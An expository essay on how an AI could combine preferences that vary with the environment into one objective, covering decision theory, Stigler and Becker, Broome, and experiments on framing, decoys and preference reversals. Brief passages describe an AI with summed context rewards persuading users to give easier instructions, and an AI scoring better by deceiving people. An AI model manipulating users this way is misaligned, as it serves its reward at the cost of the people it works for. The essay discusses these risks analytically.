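# Combining preferences that vary with the environment into one objective for an AI

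## Preferences that depend on the environment, and a two-part proposal for handling them

What people want depends partly on their circumstances. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give the example that scarcity in people's formative years favours conformity and security, while stability lets them put more weight on autonomy and self-expression. This creates a problem for an artificial intelligence (AI) meant to act on human preferences by maximising something, because it needs a single objective, and a person whose preferences change with the environment seems to have several. The problem is greater when the AI can change the environment, because it then needs some basis for choosing between environments as well as for choosing actions within them.

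In 2021 a commenter on an online forum for AI alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend) illustrated environment-dependent preferences with food. The commenter would prefer apples in the ancestral environment, where humans evolved, and Doritos in the modern one. In a transhuman environment, where technology has remade human bodies and minds, the commenter would prefer simulated wafers that trigger artificial bliss. The commenter didn't consider this a problem, because an AI need only check which environment the person is in before serving the food. On this view, preferences can vary as long as they are coherent within each environment and the person also has coherent preferences about which environment to be in.

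The commenter also proposed that an AI that controls the environment should put the person in the environment they prefer, which here is the transhuman one. But the preferred environment may depend on the present one. The modern self wants to migrate to the transhuman world, while the ancestral self finds the offer frightening and wants the stranger to go away. The commenter granted that this is an inconsistency but denied that it is a special one, comparing it to wanting an orange while holding an apple and an apple while holding an orange. In the commenter's view, any being with varying preferences needs some technique for resolving such inconsistencies. Much of this argument depends on the comparison, which nobody in the exchange tested.

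### The claim that people have no true values

The comment was a reply to a post about value learning, in which an AI infers what people want from what they do and say, so that programmers don't have to specify it in code. Two methods dominate. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes behaviour and looks for a reward function (a rule that assigns a score to each situation and action) that the behaviour would approximately maximise. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's outputs, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that score well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that both methods assume a reward or utility function describes human preferences well enough to optimise.

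The usual worry about such methods is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In his original formulation, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), a statistical pattern that has held so far is liable to break down when someone starts to use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term more broadly, for cases where people optimise a metric to improve a system and continue past the point where this helps, until it does harm. For example, a school that drills its pupils on the hundred questions of a test will raise their scores but may well worsen the education that the scores used to track. Applied to AI, the worry is that people have some true value function V, the AI has learned an imperfect stand-in for it, and optimising the stand-in hard will make the two diverge.

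The post objects to the first step because it holds that there is no V. Humans are physical systems that act somewhat like agents under a narrow range of conditions, and anyone who extracts values from such a system has to make choices: which physical system counts as the person, what state the surroundings are in at the time, how to infer preferences from behaviour, what to do when the person says different things on different days, and how to extend the result to situations the person has never met. Different choices give different values, so two observers can agree on every fact about a reluctant heroin addict and still disagree over whether the addict wants heroin.

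In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people deviate from rationality in systematic ways, so anyone inferring a reward function from people's behaviour must infer both their preferences and how they fall short of them, neither of which is observed. They show formally that even a rule favouring simpler explanations does not separate the two. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues summarise the result, that rule cannot exclude the absurd hypothesis that people act so as to frustrate their own preferences.

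Another participant was not persuaded that this means true values don't exist, arguing that every item on the author's list shows that good values are hard to infer, and that they could still exist. The same participant added that Goodhart's law works best as an impossibility argument, because optimising a proxy is dangerous even in the most favourable case, where true values exist. If they don't exist, the danger remains and is probably worse. The author replied that the criticism was aimed at a naive picture in which one grades an AI by comparing its results with the person's actual utility function, and that the open question is how to talk about misalignment without such a standard.

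Most of this disagreement goes away if one separates two senses of "values". Nobody in the exchange denied that people value things in the everyday sense. What the author denied is that each person has a single function such that any departure from it is an error. The two-part proposal largely concedes that no such function exists independently of the environment, and tries to assemble one from local pieces. (The author replied that people lack coherent preferences even within a single environment, so that the pieces are missing as well.)

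The standard description of alignment by human feedback, though now criticised, is still that it minimises the divergence between true human preferences and a learned model of them. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe it this way in 2026, but then treat values as neither fixed nor universal. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that preferences change systematically with development, context and experience, and that an AI helps change them, so the target of alignment is neither fixed nor independent of the AI.

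### What it takes for preferences to be coherent

Both halves of the proposal require coherent preferences, a term that decision theory defines fairly exactly. A preference is a comparison in which a person finds one option at least as desirable as another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from two conditions. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person finds one at least as desirable as the other. They are transitive if a person who finds C at least as desirable as B, and B at least as desirable as A, also finds C at least as desirable as A. When preferences over a finite set of options meet both conditions, one can assign every option a number so that more preferred options always get higher numbers. This assignment is called a utility function. It need not measure pleasure or any other mental quantity, and may be only a compact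 record of the comparisons.

Intransitive preferences can cost their holder money. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), imagines a university in 1955 that offers three contracts, A for a full professorship at $5,000, B for an associate professorship at $5,500, and C for an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B, because it brings more prestige for slightly less money, and B to C for the same reason. But the candidate also prefers C to A, because the gap in pay between them is large. Starting with A, the candidate pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now holds the original contract, is $60 poorer, and still prefers C to A, so the cycle can repeat.

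One can object that a candidate who knew the dean's plan would take C and refuse the next trade. Gustafsson accepts this and rearranges the offers so that foresight does not help. In the contract example, the dean first offers to let the candidate keep A for a $20 fee and end the offers there. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B. If the candidate refuses that too, the last choice is between C and A. Reasoning backwards, the candidate sees that they would choose C over A at the last step, so the middle step is really a choice between B and C, and they would choose B. The first step is then a choice between B and A minus $20, and this candidate would rather pay the $20 than have B. So the candidate pays to keep A, which they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

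The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that the money pump works only if the person can combine the options with something like money, and only if each preferred swap is always worth some non-zero sum to them, whatever has gone before. The argument is much more convincing against cycles in preferences than against gaps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report replies by Thornley and by Petersen to the money-pump argument for completeness: an agent that cannot compare certain options escapes exploitation if it never accepts something worse than an option it has already turned down. Many decision theorists therefore require only that a person could fill the gaps without contradiction. So a modern person who has no view on whether transhuman life would be better is not making a mistake. But an AI that maximises a single function still needs a number for that life, even though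 the person's preferences don't supply one.

Numbers that record only an order will not do once chance comes in, since 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 300 record the same order and give different averages. The remedy, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, is to ask people about lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Give Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1, and Bangkok must get 3/4. The expected utility of a lottery L is the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability:

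EU(L) = Σ p_k · u(O_k)

where O_k is a prize and p_k the chance of getting it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries fit this formula exactly when they are complete, transitive and satisfy two further axioms, Continuity and Independence. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option. People often violate Independence. Many prefer $2,400 for certain to a draw from 100 tickets of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. But when the choice is between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 tickets that pay $2,500, with the rest of the 100 paying nothing, many choose the 33 tickets. The only change is that 66 tickets that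 paid $2,400 under both options now pay nothing under both, so Independence requires the same choice each time. The economist Maurice Allais introduced the example in the early 1950s, and decision theorists still disagree about whether the mistake lies in people's choices or in the axiom.

Even a person whose preferences satisfy every axiom does not have a unique utility function. The holiday-maker's scale could equally run from 1 for Amsterdam to 5 for Cardiff, which puts Bangkok at 4. If u represents a person's preferences, so does a·u + b for any a greater than zero. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, and the preferences don't determine how one such scale lines up with another.

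### Outcomes, environments and standpoints

Let e be an environment, meaning the circumstances of a person's life that affect their preferences, and let x be an outcome, meaning what the person gets within an environment, such as a particular food. The per-environment utility u_e(x) represents the person's preferences among outcomes within e. For the commenter, u_ancestral(apple) > u_ancestral(Doritos), but u_modern(Doritos) > u_modern(apple). The combined objective U(x, e), which the AI would maximise, scores every pair of outcome and environment.

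Rankings of environments need one more label, because somebody has to make them from somewhere. Let s be the standpoint, the environment from which a person judges, and write e ≻_s e′ when a person in s prefers environment e to environment e′. The awkward case in the 2021 comment is then

transhuman ≻_modern modern, but ancestral ≻_ancestral transhuman.

The proposal requires a coherent ranking of environments. Each of these two standpoints may well have one, but the two rankings differ.

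Standard decision theory mostly rules out such cases by assumption. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the best-known account of choice under uncertainty, a person chooses acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world, which the person does not control. Savage also assumes State Neutrality, the axiom that learning the actual state does not change how the person ranks outcomes. If we treat environments as states, the food example violates this axiom, because the person switches from preferring Doritos to preferring apples on learning that the environment is the ancestral one. An AI that can choose the environment also violates the assumption that the chooser does not control the state.

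The obvious repair is to include the environment in the description of the outcome. The philosopher John Broome recommends much the same for apparent failures of transitivity. If the context changes how a person sees an option, he would include the context in the option's description. An apple in the ancestral environment and an apple in the modern one are then different outcomes, so valuing them differently doesn't violate State Neutrality. But U(x, e) must then include the person's comparisons between outcomes in different environments, such as an ancestral apple and a modern bag of Doritos, which no ordinary meal requires them to make.

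Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a closely related function, in which an AI has a reward R(s, c), where s is (in their notation) the current state and c the current context, such as a user's instruction. The AI adds up these rewards over time, across all the contexts it passes through. It behaves as intended within any one context, but it has an incentive to enter and stay in contexts that yield more reward, for instance by persuading the user to give easier instructions. They would prefer an AI whose preferences leave different schedules of contexts incomparable, which amounts to deliberately dropping the second half of the two-part proposal.

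If the AI can arrange everything, it doesn't need U. It can pick the environment at the top of the person's ranking and then the best outcome within it, which requires only two ordered lists. But it needs U to choose between a dull meal in the preferred environment and a superb one in the second choice, or to decide whether to take a risky route to the preferred environment that might end somewhere worse. A score of 0.9 for Doritos on the modern scale can't be compared with a score of 0.6 for wafers on the transhuman scale, because each scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit.

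Building U therefore takes several steps, and any of them can fail. Someone has to divide the world into environments, finely enough to catch the differences that matter but coarsely enough that there is something to learn about each. An AI has to learn u_e for every environment in play, including some that nobody has yet lived in. The separate utilities then need a common scale. People also have to rank the environments. How far their rankings shift with the standpoint is an empirical question, and where they do shift, someone must decide whose counts. The last questions are what the AI does when it maximises U and can move people between environments, and how far its designers should allow it to change the people whose preferences it started from.

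## Deciding what counts as an environment

How we divide the world into environments determines which of a person's choices can conflict. In an example from a post on the forum that hosted the 2021 exchange, someone prefers apples during the week and oranges at weekends. Suppose this person chooses between the two fruits every day, and an AI has a record of four weeks of choices.

The person took the apple over the orange on Friday and the orange over the apple on Saturday. If the AI ignores the day, these choices contradict each other, because no utility function can rank each fruit above the other. The AI could treat the person as indifferent, but then it would have no reason not to serve oranges all week. It could also treat the weekend choices as mistakes and serve apples every day, which would be wrong every Saturday and Sunday. Once the environment includes the type of day, the choices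 are consistent, because u_weekday(apple) > u_weekday(orange) and u_weekend(orange) > u_weekend(apple) describe two different functions.

Nothing stops one from dividing further. If the person strictly prefers one of the fruits in each environment, a division into k environments is compatible with 2^k different records:

| Division | Environments in four weeks | Records it is compatible with |
| --- | --- | --- |
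| Ignore the day | 1 | 2 |
| Weekday or weekend | 2 | 4 |
| Day of the week | 7 | 128 |
| Each date separately | 28 | 268,435,456 |

The last row treats each date as its own environment, so it covers every possible record. Everyone then meets the two-part proposal's demand for coherence within each environment, whatever they do, and the AI has no basis for choosing what to serve tomorrow. The economist Amartya Sen argues more generally, in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), that nobody can determine whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something external to the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

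Even the division that looks sensible may be wrong. The same record fits a person who doesn't care about the calendar but gets bored of apples after five days. After a week of illness without fruit, the person would want an orange on Saturday if their preference depends on the calendar, but an apple if it depends on boredom. The AI can also influence boredom, by serving apples until the person wants oranges, but it can't change what day it is. Asking the person on Friday may not help, because people can be wrong about what they will want the next day. Or the person may have one constant preference, to eat whatever they feel like at the time, which any fixed menu would frustrate.

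### Stigler and Becker's single set of tastes

An ambitious response is to deny that tastes change at all. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and look for differences in prices and incomes whenever behaviour differs. They make this plausible by changing what the utility function is about. In their theory a household doesn't get utility directly from the goods it buys. It uses them to produce more basic things, which they call commodities, such as the appreciation of music:

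U = U(Z_1, …, Z_m), where Z_i = f_i(goods, time, skills, other inputs)

Each commodity Z_i has a "shadow price", the cost to the household of producing one more unit. This price can change while U stays the same.

Stigler and Becker's main example is music. People who hear a lot of good music often want more of it later, and Stigler and Becker attribute this to a skill built up by listening, a form of "consumption capital", rather than to a change of taste. With this skill, an hour of music yields more appreciation than it did at first, so the same appreciation takes less time to produce and the person consumes more of it. Heroin has the opposite effect. Each use reduces the capacity to produce euphoria, so the same euphoria takes more heroin and the user consumes less euphoria. But if the user's demand for euphoria falls only slightly as the heroin needed for it increases, they will take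 more and more heroin to produce a shrinking amount of euphoria.

The theory also covers permanent changes in the environment. Young people usually adapt to these more than old people do. On this theory, that is because old people have skills that fit the old environment and fewer years left to benefit from learning new ones, whereas the common explanation is that the young are less attached to custom. The theory's explanation could also apply to an ancestral human who refuses to move to a transhuman world.

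If this approach worked for the 2021 example, the ancestral, modern and transhuman selves would share one utility function over, say, nourishment and pleasure, and would differ only in which foods supply them. There would be no need to put separate utilities on a common scale.

The main objection is that the approach can explain any change in behaviour. Something else will have changed too, and one can write that into the production functions. If nothing visible has changed, one can posit an invisible stock of capital. Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. They do derive testable predictions, for example that a tax on a harmfully addictive good will reduce its use only slightly, while a tax on a beneficially addictive one will reduce its use a lot. But these predictions depend on specific assumptions about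 how exposure builds or erodes capital, and a theory of changing tastes could adopt the same assumptions.

The algebra shows why. Let S be the person's skills and x the goods they buy, and substitute the production function into the utility function. The result is

u_S(x) = U(f(x, S)),

which is a utility function over goods that varies with S. So one stable function over commodities and a family of changing functions over goods can describe exactly the same purchases. The difference is that the stable version also compares a unit of euphoria before addiction with a unit after it, and it gets this comparison by assuming that U is the same function at both times. An AI that relied on it would be assuming the common scale that it was supposed to find.

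Stigler and Becker also reach the moral conclusion that a heroin user who correctly foresaw the consequences has higher utility than if someone had prevented the use. This follows from their definitions, but people who think heroin changes what its users want have no reason to accept it.

### Which differences should count

Economists can shift the variation into prices and skills, and philosophers can shift it into the description of the options, as Broome does. He also saw how easily this gets out of hand. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out his example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. This is a cycle. Maurice replies that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, whereas staying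 at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. So there are really two ways to stay at home, and his ranking is

home (instead of Rome) > Rome > mountaineering > home (instead of mountaineering),

which is perfectly transitive.

Maurice's defence sounds reasonable, but anyone with cyclic preferences can make a similar one. If every difference in context creates a new outcome, transitivity never rules anything out. Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also considers a variant that permits any distinction but requires indifference between the two outcomes unless the difference justifies a preference. Either way, someone has to judge which differences justify a preference before defining any utility function.

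Under Broome's test, a Saturday orange counts as different from a Tuesday orange only if they differ in a way worth caring about. The date seems a poor reason to distinguish them. Having time to peel the orange is a better one, and if that is the real reason, the environment should be "has time" rather than "weekend", and a midweek public holiday belongs with Saturday. The test is useful here because it leads to a description that will carry over to new cases. But a person may like oranges on Saturdays for no further reason, and an AI that is supposed to serve this person should not ignore that preference.

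The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz takes this other side, arguing that an outcome should include everything that matters to the agent, even if the agent's goals are unreasonable. He sees no special status in describing outcomes as material goods. *Objects of revealed preference* makes the related point that economists' utility functions often misrepresent people's values because they leave out concerns such as what remains for others.

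Another philosopher, James Dreier, suggests finding out what matters to Maurice by asking him whether he cares about the relation between mountaineering and staying at home. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer home-instead-of-Rome to mountaineering, a choice nobody could offer him. Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who has the same cyclic preferences for a different reason: going to Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. Her reason is as good as Maurice's, but she fails the test because she loves skiing and would still choose the mountains over home. Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes that the description of a choice captures what is relevant to the person, and that a separate theory is needed to say what is relevant. Nobody has a complete theory of this kind, and Hudík observes in *When x Becomes x′* that choice theorists have relied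 on intuition and modelling skill to decide when options on different menus are the same.

Schwarz's criterion seems the better starting point for an AI that acts for a particular person, since the aim is to serve what that person cares about. However, the evidence that a difference matters must come from something other than the choice that the difference is meant to explain. Maurice's claim that he hates to look like a coward is some evidence if he also avoids looking like one at work, but very weak evidence if he makes it only when someone points out the cycle in his preferences.

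### Choices that depend on the menu

Sen has two examples in which adding an option changes a person's choice among the old ones. A dinner guest who can take the last apple or nothing takes nothing, but takes an apple if there are two. Someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Both patterns violate the standard conditions for consistent choice, but neither seems irrational.

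The explanations are different, though. The dinner guest learns nothing from the second apple. The guest follows a rule against taking the last apple, and the rule doesn't apply when there are two. The person offered cocaine, by contrast, learns something about the host. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) shows that the tea case can be explained with fixed preferences over what actually happens. The person prefers tea in a house free of cocaine to staying at home, and prefers staying at home to tea in a house where people use it. If the host offers only tea, the house could be either kind, but if the host also offers cocaine, it must be one where people use it.

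For the apples, Bossert and Suzumura keep a single preference and add the norm separately. They write a norm as a list of pairs, each containing a menu and an option one may not choose from it. A person's choices are rational given the norm if some fixed preference relation ranks each chosen option at least as high as every other permitted option on the menu. The dinner guest's list has one entry, which forbids the apple when the menu is "one apple or nothing". A preference for an apple over nothing then fits both choices.

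This repair works, but the familiar problem returns if one can write the norm after seeing the choices, because a norm that forbids everything except what the person took makes any behaviour rational. Bossert and Suzumura place almost no limits on the norm (it must permit at least one option on each menu), so anyone using their method needs independent evidence that the norm exists. Such evidence is easy to find for the rule against taking the last apple, since other guests also follow it.

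An AI assistant often sets the menu of options a person chooses from, for example by deciding which three restaurants or job offers to show. If the menu affects the person's choice, it is part of the environment, so the assistant changes the environment every time it makes a list.

### Four changes that look alike

If someone who always took apples starts taking oranges, at least four causes would produce the same record of choices. One should therefore find out what changed before creating a new environment with its own utility function.

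The person may have a new belief, perhaps because they heard that the apples carry a dangerous pesticide. If this is false and they find out, they will go back to apples. *Description invariance* (Fisher, 2023) describes a less obvious case, in which a person doesn't recognise that two descriptions refer to the same thing. Someone who refuses a dish under one name and orders it under another may not know that it is the same dish.

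A person's preferences may also change because there is now a better way to get the same thing. Someone who eats fruit for the vitamin C will switch to oranges when they become the cheaper source. Similarly, people would stop wanting dollars if dollars no longer bought anything, and we wouldn't call that a change in their values. An AI that had learned "this person wants dollars" as a basic fact would keep collecting them after they became worthless.

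Satiation and mood are temporary. Someone who has just eaten four apples doesn't want a fifth but will want one a day later, even though they have learned nothing new and apples are still good for the same things.

The remaining possibility is that the person's final preference, what they want for its own sake, has changed. They know everything they knew before, the apples are just as good, they have not eaten one for a week, and they now like oranges better. Only this case clearly calls for a new per-environment utility. A single utility function can cover the other cases if the model includes the person's beliefs, which means serve which ends, and a variable such as the time since the last apple.

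The food example from 2021 may involve no change in final preferences. If the commenter eats for pleasure throughout, then apples, Doritos and bliss wafers could each be the best available source of it. The ancestral self's refusal is harder to interpret because the commenter's description fits two explanations. The ancestral self may not know what the stranger is offering, in which case explaining the offer would end the refusal, and the two standpoints might agree. Or it may understand the offer and not value artificial bliss, in which case there is a real conflict.

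Current methods mostly don't separate these cases. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the outside state (the relevant facts about the world) from the person's "cognitive state" (everything internal that affects how they evaluate an event, including values, beliefs and emotions). The paper uses this broad term because methods that learn rewards from human behaviour pick up all of these together. Such a method may infer that people prefer clickbait because they click on it, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose.

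Carroll and colleagues think that satiation and changes of belief should generally not count as changes in a person's reward function. If someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want an assistant to serve another, it is at least debatable whether their values have changed. But they add that any attempt to separate the factors takes a normative stance. If designers treat beliefs as part of the outside state, they have to make sure that the AI can't score better by deceiving the person. One way is to evaluate every event as the person would if their beliefs were correct. This is straightforward for the pesticide but much less so for the ancestral self, because explaining to someone why artificial bliss is worth having is hard to distinguish from persuading them. Carroll and colleagues also expect that designers will sometimes have to lump preferences together with other factors that are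 too hard to model.

The distinction between outside and inside also matters for newcomers. A person who arrived from the ancestral environment yesterday is in the modern environment but still has ancestral tastes. If the AI considers only present surroundings, it will assume this person has modern tastes and serve them Doritos. So the label for an environment has to include enough of the person's history to distinguish newcomers, or the model needs a separate variable for how far the person has adapted.

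### Testing a division

There is no formula for the right division, but one can test a proposed division against the person's behaviour and against what they say. Four checks seem most useful:

- Learn the preferences from some of the record and predict the rest. For the fruit, three weeks should be enough to predict the fourth, and a finer division earns its place only if it predicts better.
- Identify the environment without looking at the choice. A calendar can tell the AI that it is Saturday. If the only sign of an "orange mood" is that the person took an orange, the label explains nothing.
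- Change one factor and hold the others fixed. Offering fruit on a Saturday after a week without apples separates the calendar from boredom.
- Ask the person, preferably before the choice, whether the difference matters to them. People can be wrong about this, so their answer is evidence and not a verdict.

If environments are divided too coarsely, a person's preferences within one environment will appear to reverse. The person seems indifferent or careless, but the apparent errors follow a pattern, clustering on certain days, on certain menus or after certain meals. Averaging over these choices makes the problem worse, because the AI may settle on a compromise that suits nobody. For example, a thermostat that learns one preferred temperature for day and night will be too cold in the evening and too warm at three in the morning.

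When the division is too fine, many environments contain only one observation, so the AI fits past behaviour perfectly but predicts poorly. It also never finds an inconsistency, which should be a warning, since people make mistakes and sometimes want incompatible things in the same circumstances. A good division leaves some of these inconsistencies for the AI to deal with when it learns the preferences within each environment.

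These checks all need a record, and none exists for an environment nobody has lived in. The label "transhuman" alone gives the AI nothing to learn from. The AI can extrapolate to some extent if the environment is described by factors that already vary between people, such as how scarce food is, how their bodies respond to food and how much they know, but the description may miss whatever is really new.

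## Learning what a person prefers within one environment

Once someone has divided the world into environments, the two-part proposal has the AI learn a utility u_e for each one, which assumes that such a u_e exists. Charlie Steiner, who wrote the 2021 post on value learning, denied this in his reply to the commenter. We learn what people prefer from the choices they make, not by reading a number for each outcome from their brains. If we offer someone Doritos or an apple and they say "apple", we update our picture of what they like. Steiner thinks this picture describes a tendency to act in ways that make sense in terms of preferences, and that this tendency is sometimes irrational, even in a single environment.

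This is a problem because the proposal is recursive. It builds a person's overall utility function out of smaller ones for particular environments, and those could be built out of even smaller ones, say for lunches at work and lunches at home. The construction has to stop somewhere, and the AI must then infer the smallest functions directly from facts about the person. If people don't act as utility maximisers at that level either, inferring those functions runs into the same problem that the construction was supposed to solve.

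One answer is that a good approximation may still exist. The participant unpersuaded by Steiner's post granted that no utility function predicts a person exactly, but found this uncontroversial and not very interesting. Steiner needs the stronger claim that none comes close enough to be useful, and this participant didn't think he had argued for it. Steiner thought it legitimate to reply that we should just get better at inferring utility functions, but added that somebody would have to specify what "better" means.

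How closely the function must fit a person's preferences depends on what the AI does with it. An AI that suggests lunch can misjudge one day in ten without much harm. An AI that searches a huge range of outcomes for the highest score will tend to find those where the function is most wrong, which is the danger Goodhart's law describes. So the size of people's inconsistencies matters, as does whether they are random or follow a pattern.

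### How inconsistent people are in fixed circumstances

Psychologists and economists have studied one inconsistency, the preference reversal, for more than fifty years. Experimenters show people two bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize (the P-bet) and one with a low chance of a large prize (the $-bet). They ask which bet people would rather play and, separately, how much money each bet is worth to them. According to *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, a substantial proportion of people typically choose the P-bet but put a higher value on the $-bet.

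If someone chooses the P-bet over the $-bet but values the P-bet at $6 and the $-bet at $8, no utility function fits both the choice and the valuations. The valuations mean that they are indifferent between the P-bet and $6, and between the $-bet and $8. Since they prefer $8 to $6, transitivity implies that they prefer the $-bet to the P-bet, which contradicts their choice.

*Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* offered 24 people each choice twice. They chose the P-bet both times for 66% of the pairs and the $-bet both times for only 13%, yet they bid more for the $-bet in 61% of the pairs. The sample was small, but *Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making* reports a similar reversal among 98 people who compared a smaller, sooner reward with a larger, later one. They chose the sooner reward 74% of the time but bid more for it only 31% of the time. For losses, the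 gap between choices and bids went in the opposite direction.

*Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* is evidence against the explanation that reversals happen because the valuation task makes bets hard to compare. Its introduction also mentions that different ways of asking people for their preferences can produce different rankings, which matters to anyone who allocates resources according to those preferences. An AI that learns from both choices and ratings faces the same problem.

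The wording of a choice also affects which option people prefer. *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* reprints a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, in which officials expect a disease to kill 600 people. One group chooses between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Another group chooses between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. Both groups are offered the same two programmes, but 72% of the first group took the certain option and only 22% of the second did.

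*Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* put this problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries. The framing effect varied in size between countries and was larger among people under more stress. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a preregistered replication of several well-known problems, found that 84% of people avoided risk when a choice concerned gains, compared with 56% when it concerned losses. Another of its problems failed to replicate, as people were not significantly more willing to spend 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 purchase (11%) than on a $125 one (7%).

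Framing effects persist even when the two descriptions are complete and match each other, as DeKay (2026) found in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*. So the effect can't be explained only by what the disease descriptions leave out, such as the other 400 people in "200 people will be saved". A better objection to calling the participants inconsistent is that most of these experiments compare groups, so they don't show that any particular person gave contradictory answers. If the two groups in the 1981 study were alike, at least half of the people would have answered the two versions differently (72% minus 22%). But the effect is weaker when one person sees both versions, which suggests that some people correct themselves when they notice the contradiction.

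The third kind of inconsistency comes from decoys, which are options that almost nobody wants. *Deviations of rational choice* recounts an experiment in which Itamar Simonson and Tversky offered one group $6 or a nice pen, and 36% took the pen. A second group could also choose a plain pen. Only 2% took it, but the share who took the nice pen rose to 46%. This violates regularity, the condition that adding options to a menu can't make anyone more likely to choose an option already on it. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* writes this condition as P(i | C′) ≤ P(i | C), where i is an option on menu C, and menu C′ contains everything in C and more.

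Such behaviour can follow from stable attitudes that don't form a utility function. In the model of *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026), a decoy changes the ranks of the original options on each attribute. Suppose a buyer ranks wines by quality and by price and cares slightly more about price. Wine X has higher quality and wine Y is cheaper, so the buyer takes Y. The shop then adds Z, which is lower in quality and more expensive than X but higher in quality than Y. X is now two places ahead of Y on quality and still one place behind on price, so a buyer who adds up ranks may switch to X.

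The evidence is more mixed for decoys than for reversals and framing. *Impacts of Visualizations on Decoy Effects* found that a decoy raised the target's share from 53.8% to 64.8% overall but had no significant effect on the choice of a phone plan. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* found no effect with lotteries, and cites three studies that found none in naturalistic choices without numbers. But *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* found the effect in a large set of real wine purchases in the UK, though frequent buyers showed far less of it than occasional buyers.

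The wine result suggests that inconsistencies shrink where people have experience. This is relevant to a later forum post, *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, which goes further than Steiner and argues that humans and other animals have no fixed utility function, only values that influence decisions in particular contexts. One reply accepted much of this but predicted that the influences would come to interfere with each other less. People would then resolve the contradictions they notice in matters they care about, but would never maximise a single function.

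Several psychologists also doubt that this behaviour is irrational. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, argues that framing effects point to adaptive processes behind human judgement. *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* reports that a decoy's influence depends on how well the feature it highlights predicts a good outcome, so people may be using a cue that usually works. The behaviour would then be reasonable, but an AI still could not represent it with one utility function over bets, programmes or pens.

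Dividing environments further, so that "200 saved" is one environment and "400 die" another, would not fix the two-part proposal. The division would predict people's choices well, and the AI could tell which environment it was in without looking at the choice. But if we asked people whether the difference matters to them, few would say that the wording should decide who lives. An AI that writes the question could also control the answer by choosing the wording.

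### When the same question gets a different answer

The experiments above all change something, if only the wording, but Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people the same question again. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They knew eight facts about each patient, including the number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, over up to two weeks.

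When people repeated a comparison, they departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient and less consistent when there were more trade-offs. People who weighed many facts were also less consistent than people who relied on a few. The circumstances varied slightly, because the researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the position of the patients to keep people from simply remembering their answers. Some of the changes in answers may therefore be small framing effects.

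Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict the answers. They compared people whose answers and apparent decision rules both stayed stable with people whose answers and apparent rules both changed. Neural networks that each learned from one person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 that learned from everyone's answers together, but this model did worse than the individual networks for every group.

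Part of this gap is unavoidable. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time at random, no model can predict more than 80% of their answers to that question. But noise at a constant rate wouldn't make predictions worse over time, and for the unstable group, errors increased with the number of questions since training. This trend was significant for three of the four sessions on which the researchers trained models. So some of these people were probably changing how they decided.

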